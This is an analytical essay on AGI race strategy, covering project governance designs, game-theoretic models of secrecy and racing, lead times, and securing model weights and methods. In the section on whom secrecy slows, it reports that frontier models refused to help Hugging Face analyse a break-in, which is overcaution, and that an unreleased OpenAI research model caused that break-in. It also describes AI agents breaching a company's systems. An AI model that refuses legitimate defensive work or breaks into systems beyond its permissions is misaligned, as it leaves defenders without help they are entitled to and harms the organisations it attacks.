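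| Design | Who commands | What outsiders get | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US project with seven safety features (Hastings-Woodhouse) | The US government | Only what the added features require | The US government |
| International project (Forethought) | A board of member states, with 52% of votes for the US | Restricted access and a share of the equity, for countries that agree not to train frontier models | The US, by vote; other founders, through kill switches |
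| Open global investment (Bostrom) | One or more companies, under government rules | Shares, some voting rights, and whatever products the companies may sell | The host government |

Hastings-Woodhouse's design is the closest to Aschenbrenner's and would require the least diplomacy. Its main weakness is that the government would have to enforce limits on itself. If a safety feature slowed the project when China seemed to be catching up, the officials who wanted to drop the feature would also be in charge of it.

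Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes having other governments act as a check on the project. The design copies Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because of their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make it more likely that China would join later.

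Members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The training runs might be three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. According to the note, this would bring AGI sooner in exchange for a lead that would give the project time to pause.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, whether to release its weights and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five others, and any four founders could block a decision. The note doesn't list continuing a training run among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably continue one over everyone else's objections.

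The other founders would have two physical safeguards. Their leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and divide them so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founders to agree. These safeguards are the weakest part of the design. Half the data centres would be on American soil, where a government that had decided to take over could send soldiers and engineers to disable the switches. It might also wait until the founders had unlocked the weights to run the model. The note presents bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power as greater concerns, and describes its support for the idea as tentative.

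*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes the third design, which doesn't need a treaty. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments all over the world would buy shares in them. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and no foreign country could own more than, say, 20%. The host government could block dangerous products, vet staff and halt work on stronger models until they met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies. Foreign investors, including Chinese ones, would profit from an American success, which might give them less reason to sabotage it.

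Bostrom points out that the industry is already fairly close to this. It has since moved closer, because Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, as Mowshowitz notes. Companies that sell access to their models could also adopt Kokotajlo's proposals without rebuilding their businesses. But shareholders have no automatic right to see incident transcripts or private risk reports, and publishing these might lower the value of their shares, so regulators would have to demand the disclosures.

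The main weakness is the government's promise. Bostrom admits that an AGI company with enormous profits and few employees would be a tempting target for nationalisation, so he suggests spreading data centres across several countries to make a seizure harder. But a government can also leave the company in private hands and restrict who it can sell to, as Washington did to Anthropic in June. A foreign shareholder would still have owned part of the company but had no more access to its best AI than anyone else abroad. Bostrom therefore expects rivals such as China to keep their own AGI projects even if they invest in America's.

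## Is the race winner-take-all?

Bostrom's plan offers foreigners a share of the winner's profits, which is attractive only if life under another country's AGI would be tolerable. Many supporters of a closed national project doubt that it would be, because they expect every other state to be powerless against the first one that builds AGI.

People often call a race to AGI zero-sum. Supporters of racing usually mean by this that the race is winner-take-all, so that a rival's victory would be as bad for their country as a catastrophe. In a strictly zero-sum race, one side's gain would always equal the other's loss, but a loss of control over AGI could ruin both sides at once.

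Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finishing line. Countries compete over economic growth, but they don't race to a particular GDP, because reaching it wouldn't end the competition. A decisive strategic advantage would end it, but if AGI doesn't provide one, the country that comes second can catch up or join forces with others against the winner, so losing is much less frightening.

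### The value of second place

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a country values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Let *w* be the value it puts on a rival winning safely, *p* its own chance of winning, and *r* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, whoever wins. On average, a policy is then worth:

(1 − *r*)(*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the second is what the country can expect if it avoids one. In this illustration, racing gives the country a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of catastrophe. Restraint, meaning going more slowly and taking more precautions, gives it a 50% chance of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe.

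| Value of a rival's safe win (*w*) | Racing is worth | Restraint is worth | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Racing |
| 1/6 | 0.525 | 0.525 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.675 | Restraint |

Whether racing is the better choice depends on whether second place is worth more or less than a sixth as much as first. Two advisers who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether to race if one values life under a Chinese AGI at a tenth of an American victory and the other at a quarter.

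Even in a winner-take-all race (*w* = 0), restraint would be slightly better than racing if racing carried a 36% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

The example also leaves out China's response, and the case for racing depends on that as well as on what AGI can do. If America's decision to race makes China race too, America's chance of winning might fall back to 50% while the risk stays at 30%. Racing would then be worth only 0.35 at *w* = 0, well below restraint. But if China is going to race whatever America does, restraint might leave America with a 30% chance of winning without reducing the risk. In that case racing is better unless second place is as good as first.

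### What formal models say about secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability score, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working properly and a 20% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

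Armstrong and colleagues use the same payoffs as the calculation above, but describe them in terms of "enmity", which equals 1 − *w*. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Dropping some precautions makes a team more likely to win, but also makes disaster more likely if it does.

They solve the model under three assumptions: each team knows no team's capability, only its own, or every team's. The table applies their formulas to a case where the largest possible capability gap counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

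| Teams | Value of a rival's safe win (*w*) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The danger falls when teams care less about losing, and usually when there are fewer teams. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, having more teams can reduce the danger. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

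Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous. When everyone can see that two teams are nearly level, both have a strong reason to drop precautions. A capable team that can't see its rivals will assume that it is probably ahead, so it can be more careful.

This partly supports a closed national project. Merging the laboratories would reduce the number of teams, and hiding capability results would stop a rival from seeing how close the race was. But the benefit of secrecy in the table is at most nine percentage points, and it almost disappears with five teams. A project can't be in the safest column because it knows its own results. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and find that openness can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

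*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes one assumption in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that the highest score always wins. Because research also involves luck, the paper adds a number, *m*, for how decisive a small lead is. If one of two states is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows very large the model approaches the original.

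In the main example, secrecy is safer than openness only when *m* is above about 6. At 6, a state that dropped half its precautions while an equally capable rival kept all of them would win about 95% of the time, so a race has to be very sensitive to small advantages before secrecy helps. In a less decisive race, openness lets weak states see that they are too far behind to win, which gives them less reason to gamble.

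In the paper's historical cases, a breakthrough sometimes set off a race and sometimes did not. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without setting off a race. The Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the United States hurried to catch up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early on, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy is better near the end. Aschenbrenner expects steady, predictable progress followed by an intelligence explosion, which sounds like a very decisive race. On his assumptions, the newer model also gives a project close to AGI a reason to hide its capability results. It gives no reason to hide safety findings, because it covers only secrecy about who is ahead.

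A long lead may not make the race safe either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the danger when the rivals are very hostile. Aschenbrenner wants America to use a long lead to work on safety, but these results suggest a desperate rival might respond by taking more risks.

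Other models are about how states might avoid the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Keeping the bargain is in each side's interest, but when the prize is large, this is true only for some sizes of the gap between them. A "share none" policy would rule out the deal, because the leader would have nothing to offer.

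Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, describes conditions under which every developer would share everything. The gains from pooled knowledge must be large, inspections must be affordable, and developers must be able to punish any of the others that cheats. Young only sketches the proofs. The argument also assumes that the developers keep dealing with one another, so that one who cheats today suffers for it later. If AGI gave the cheater a decisive advantage, nobody could punish it, so the model works best when the race isn't winner-take-all.

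A few scholars think that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Sarah Kreps argues this in a paper in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

### How long leads last

The clearest public measure of a lead is how long it takes others to match the best model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. China's best public model was therefore at most 93 days behind on this index. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

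The lag shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November 2026. If leads were already compounding, these figures should be growing.

Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Its researcher Barry finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking, one of the abilities that worries governments most, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

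The gap may even be closing on longer tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. But Mozilla campaigns for open software, and a single strong release can change a trend like this. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed laboratories to gain an advantage by training models directly on feedback from their users. If so, a closed national project would give up one source of a lasting lead, because it would have few users.

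*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that it makes no sense to sacrifice safety rules for a lead that disappears within months. It notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The argument is strong as long as leads keep disappearing, but people who expect an intelligence explosion think leads will stop disappearing when it matters most.

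These figures leave out unreleased models. They also describe an industry that sells its models to the public, which helps competitors learn from them. A closed project would deny rivals that help, so it might keep its lead for longer unless they stole its methods. Even so, the present lag is much shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks would bring military dominance.

### Whether leads have started to compound

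A short lead could become decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two projects are three months apart, and each becomes ten times faster once its AI reaches a certain level. The leader works at the higher speed for three months before its rival reaches that level. Its lead is still three months, but is now worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. If the speed-up is only twofold, the lead is worth six months.

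The leader would still have to use this advantage quickly. Three months might be enough to write new software but is very little time to build weapons and train an army to use them.

Recent reports disagree about how much AI is already speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

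Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

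In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International: *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report is better evidence because it gives figures rather than an executive's impression. Laboratories may also differ, since METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

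A twofold speed-up would be remarkable, but it is far from the tenfold speed-up that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on. The evidence so far suggests that research is getting faster in at least one company and that its competitors are still keeping up. It can't show whether they will keep up if the speed-up grows.

### Is China in this race?

China's government wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Angela Zhang, whose research Abiri cites, argues that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large technology companies towards AI and other core technologies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. OpenAI warned the American government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", though it was arguing for lighter regulation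 at the time.

None of this shows that China is racing for a decisive strategic advantage. A government can want the world's best AI industry for the same reasons it wants the best car industry. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. That fits Ding's account of how countries grow strong better than Aschenbrenner's.

Chinese laboratories' open releases also seem inconsistent with a race that only one country can win. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten important open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026, nine of them Chinese. A state that thought its companies were a few months from a decisive weapon would probably not let them release their best models for anyone to use and study.

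But releasing weights also makes sense for a company that is behind. It attracts customers who wouldn't otherwise trust a Chinese supplier, and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices. A company that caught up might stop releasing them. Beijing could also order its laboratories to keep their weights secret if it came to see AGI as Washington does, and it could already have a separate, secret project. The releases are good evidence that China doesn't treat today's models as decisive, but weaker evidence about what it would do closer to AGI.

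### Two mistaken races

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two occasions when the United States rushed to build a weapon because it wrongly believed that an enemy was doing the same.

Scientists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first, and their fear helped to start the Manhattan Project. But Germany decided against a full-scale effort in June 1942. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

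These reasons weaken Aschenbrenner's use of the graphite story to argue for secrecy. If Germany lacked the time and resources to build a bomb, Szilard's success in keeping one measurement secret may have made little difference.

In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter. He resigned, the only scientist on the project to do so. Officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

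The second mistake was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union might have several hundred missiles able to reach America as early as 1959. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four such missiles, while America had about forty.

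Secrecy helped both mistakes last. The US Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but the officials in charge sidelined their views. The government classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, so few people learned that the gap had never existed. America kept building missiles anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same case to show how secrecy can lead a state to take more risks when it wrongly thinks it is behind.

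Belfield thinks these efforts brought forward the bomb by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years, though these estimates are guesses. Commenters on his essay objected that he judges the decisions with hindsight. A Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it could justify an American project. In terms of the earlier calculation, *w* was close to zero. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to begin, but he is more troubled that almost nobody stopped when they got better information.

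Another reader complained that two cases don't make a pattern, and Belfield's own examples include the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years, with help from spies. Belfield also describes a case that should worry supporters of restraint. President Nixon publicly ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union assumed that America would cheat and built the largest such programme in history.

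Belfield recommends that governments look for signs of a rival's project before starting their own. They could watch for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, track where large numbers of chips go, and follow public spending.

### Who gains if development is centralised

Supporters of a closed project assume that if one state ends up in control of AGI, that state can be their own. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight possible futures, four in which AGI development is centralised and four in which several actors develop it.

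| Who gains | Several developers | Centralised development |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A coalition of democracies leads | "The New '90s": America dominates as it did after the Cold War |
| America's adversaries | "Cold War 2" | "Authoritarian Advantage": China leads |
| Neither | "The Wild Frontier" | "The AGI Coup" |
| Nobody, because development stops | "The Corked Bottle" | "Mushroom Cloud Computing" |

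Pavel and colleagues developed the scenarios from published research and 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They chose extreme outcomes over likely ones, so the table doesn't show how probable each is. It does show that a monopoly is neither necessary nor sufficient for America to win.

The outcome of the race may depend heavily on how centralised AGI development is. If it is centralised, either the United States or an adversary could gain a very large advantage. If several actors develop AGI, they might share governance, or private groups might become much more powerful and cause instability. A closed national project would therefore raise the stakes of winning, but America would benefit only if it won and its leaders, rather than the AGI, were still in charge afterwards.

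*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds dangers that all states share, such as misuse and loss of control, to a series of models of the race. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation. A government that believed in them would value a rival's safe victory more highly relative to the catastrophe that might happen instead, and would need to gain more from racing to accept the risk.

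## Can the secrets be kept?

A lead lasts only until a rival obtains what produced it. A closed project could lose its secrets in four ways. A thief could copy the model weights. Someone who knows the project's methods could reveal them, on purpose or by accident. A rival could distil the model by training an imitation on its answers. Or a rival's researchers could make the same discovery independently.

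| How the secret is lost | What the rival gains | What a "share none" policy does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A finished model | Helps indirectly, because a model with no outside users can run on an isolated network |
| Leakage through people | Methods for building later models | Stops publications and conference talks, but not spies or careless staff |
| Copying from outputs | An imitation of the model | Nearly ends it, as long as outsiders never see the answers |
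| Independent discovery | The same method | Removes some hints, but cannot prevent it |

Theft and leaks depend mostly on how well the project guards what it keeps, and declining to publish is the easy part of that.

### Guarding the weights

The standard guide to the problem is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Aschenbrenner drew on. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and found real cases of most. They then defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

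| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
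| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The levels build on one another. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as keeping weights on guarded servers and off laptops. Level 3 guards against theft by employees, so few people may use the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 puts the critical protections into hardware, because states hoard software flaws unknown to anyone else. At level 5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers of security, and nobody goes near them unsupervised.

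Frontier model weights fill terabytes, so hardware that limits how fast data can leave a room also slows theft. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some considered them very useful, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible", because some of the equipment didn't exist yet and no combination of standard products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. It thought companies would probably need help from the national security community, because governments know things about foreign intelligence agencies that companies don't. Several of the experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

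This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a company can't stop a determined state by itself, but it doesn't show that the state has to run the laboratory. Officials could vet a company's staff, warn it about attacks and inspect its equipment. Government agencies are vulnerable too, and RAND includes American intelligence agencies among its examples of organisations that spent heavily on security and still suffered serious breaches.

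The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 is meant to stop. If ten of these targeted one project, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 40%.

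A "share none" policy makes level 5 easier to reach, because the hardest part is protecting a model while people use it. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, quote Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, as saying there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract its weights. A project with no customers can keep its model offline. But an army that wanted to use its AGI at hundreds of bases would have to connect it to a network, and would lose much of this advantage.

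### Progress since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 requirements for the top security level. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to arrange, and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The AI Futures Project expects AI able to replace the best researchers to arrive sooner, probably in 2027. Nevo has proposed a faster national effort in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

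Some developers were much less secure. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would fail RAND's second security level.

How much inconvenience the rules cause depends on how many people they cover. Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton that most laboratory work doesn't require reading the full weights directly, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Protecting methods would affect far more people.

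### Secrets in people's heads

A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same five levels to methods. It draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, who considered human spying and careless talk the most serious threat. Methods are harder to secure than weights because they are spread across many files and people. Some of the most valuable are also short enough to explain at a party, as the workshop's participants said of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

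Whoever steals a method still needs chips, data and good engineers to use it. A state without them would have to sell the method or wait until it had them.

The main defence is compartmentalisation. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. By level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted spy can learn only one part of the work. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this is particularly awkward in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas.

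The other measures would change employees' lives. Level 4 requires employees to report personal relationships, tightly limits their foreign travel, and makes them take holidays, during which a colleague might notice something odd in their work. Level 5 adds on-site living quarters and bans remote work on protected methods. The experts who wanted these rules and their critics generally agreed that the threat was real and that the rules would be very burdensome, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. Aschenbrenner's example of a 10% slowdown seems optimistic for a laboratory run like this.

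An AI assistant that can read the whole codebase may also reveal one team's secrets to another, so level 4 bans assistants that run on outside servers. The choice would be harder for a project that used AI to automate its research, because the automated researchers would work best with access to everything, but then a single compromised system would hold every compartment's secrets.

### The security incidents of October 2026

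Cathedral, a security startup, said in October that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents reportedly got in through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*) and found routes into sales, personnel and IT systems (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), they reached information including meeting notes, pay details and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

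Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the intrusion hadn't exposed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed off the access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

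The weights weren't in these systems, which is unsurprising because salespeople don't need them. Notes and chat messages are more worrying because methods can leak through them. No public evidence shows that Cathedral found any methods, but a spy who got that far would at least learn who worked on what and how much they earned, which is useful for recruiting them.

A state project would have personnel files that could be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. American officials linked the hackers to China.

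In the other incident, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October who was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. A recorder is better suited to stealing ideas than terabytes of weights. A military site would make this sort of theft harder by searching people at the door, but it would still have to trust them not to reveal what they remembered.

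### What Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was far stricter about secrecy than any AI company. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people, and the FBI checked their backgrounds, according to Tschirhart and Stockton. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, did not appear on maps. Its scientists lived behind fences, and censors read their mail. Even so, at least half a dozen people passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

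| Spy | Position | What the spy passed on | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably John Cairncross | British civil servant | A British committee's finding that a uranium bomb was feasible | 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born physicist in the British team | Work on separating uranium, then a detailed description of the plutonium bomb | 1941–49 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | The principle of implosion, which sets off the plutonium bomb | 1944–45 |
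| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Rough sketches of moulds for the bomb's explosive parts | 1945 |
| George Koval | Soviet agent in the US Army, at plants in Tennessee and Ohio | Information about producing plutonium and polonium | 1944–46 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Reports and small samples of uranium | 1945 |

Fuchs was the most valuable spy. In June 1945, six weeks before the first nuclear test, he met the courier Harry Gold in Santa Fe and gave him a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. Gold then went to Albuquerque to collect sketches from Greenglass. Julius Rosenberg had recruited Greenglass, his brother-in-law, and the United States executed Rosenberg and his wife Ethel in 1953. Hall had volunteered in New York in October 1944, around his nineteenth birthday. Moscow could check Fuchs's reports against his.

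Compartmentalisation was weaker at Los Alamos than elsewhere in the Manhattan Project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, held regular meetings where its scientists discussed one another's problems, because he thought this would help solve them faster. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, disliked the meetings but tolerated them. A director of an AGI project would face the same choice between secrecy and speed.

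American officials also learned of the spying too late to do much about it. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. The government never prosecuted Hall and didn't reveal his spying to the public until 1995, when it released decoded Soviet messages. In 2019 historians identified another spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer. It is still unclear what he passed on.

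The Soviet bomb tested on 29 August 1949 closely copied the American plutonium design. A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, about two or three years later than it did. These estimates are uncertain because Soviet scientists rechecked much of the American work and the programme was also short of uranium. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific leader, thought that uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year.

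More than four years passed between Fuchs's visit to Santa Fe and the first Soviet atomic test, because the Soviet Union needed more than a design. It also had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Someone who steals model weights needs only enough chips to run them, and China already has many chips, so the theft could help a rival within days. Stealing AI methods is more like stealing the bomb design, because the thief still has to train a model, but that should take months rather than years.

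### Copying and rediscovery

Companies that sell access to a model can limit how many questions each customer asks and block suspicious accounts, but they can't stop people from learning from the answers. Researchers have even recovered part of an OpenAI model's weights by querying it, according to Tschirhart and Stockton. AI has no protection equivalent to cryptography's. Nevo points out that decades of testing have shown that a cryptographic system can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it.

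Closing the model to outsiders almost removes this route, which is the clearest advantage of a "share none" policy. It also denies competitors the hints they would get from seeing what the model can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Once competitors could see that the idea worked, they could look for their own way to do it.

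Even so, no amount of security at an American project can stop a Chinese rival from making the same discovery independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may stay valuable for years.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a rule for estimating how long a rival will take to obtain a secret capability. If the rival has several independent routes to it, each with a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, the average wait is one divided by the sum of their success rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that theft and leaks would each succeed 0.3 times a year, copying 0.4 times and independent discovery 0.5 times. The average wait would be eight months.

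| What the project achieves | Combined rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Ends copying | 1.1 | 11 months |
| Ends copying and halves theft and leaks | 0.8 | 15 months |
| Ends all three | 0.5 | 24 months |

Good security triples the wait in this example, but even perfect security can't extend it beyond two years. If rivals would make the discovery themselves sooner, the limit would be lower. The rule also assumes that the routes are independent, but a spy who stole half a method could make the rest easier to discover.

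### Whom secrecy slows down

Secrecy also delays people the government would like to help. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and asked commercial frontier models to analyse the evidence. According to Commey, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. OpenAI later found that one of its unreleased research models was the main cause of the break-in.

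Commey uses a model to study when restrictions hold back honest users more than determined attackers. It starts with a laboratory that has already built an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can restrict access, give selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with almost no restrictions.

The mathematical model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states, can steal the AI model or find a substitute. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, can also look for a substitute, but they have less money and can't steal. Opportunistic attackers would use the AI model only if it were easy to get. The time it takes to find a substitute is random, with a constant chance of success at any moment, as in the table above.

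Commey's main result is that restricting a model gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). An immediate release would add the same share of the model's usefulness for that group at that date. In Commey's illustrative baseline, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After one year, an immediate release would therefore have added 39% of the model's usefulness for adversaries and 50% for defenders, assuming the model is equally useful to both.

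That doesn't make release the better policy. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they would gain nearly the full benefit. Nobody can recall published weights. The comparison also reverses if defenders are quicker. If adversaries would otherwise wait five years and defenders eight months, release would add 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

Commey also finds that, under some conditions, release becomes better than restriction once adversaries can find substitutes quickly enough. If misuse by opportunists would be severe enough, restriction is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If a rival state already has an equivalent model, restriction does not hinder that state and deprives defenders of their tools, so only the misuse and other harm it prevents can justify it.

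A head start helps defenders only if they finish installing protection before adversaries find a substitute. On the baseline figures, a one-year head start gives a representative defender about a 70% chance of doing so. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance is 11%, and extending the head start indefinitely barely improves it.

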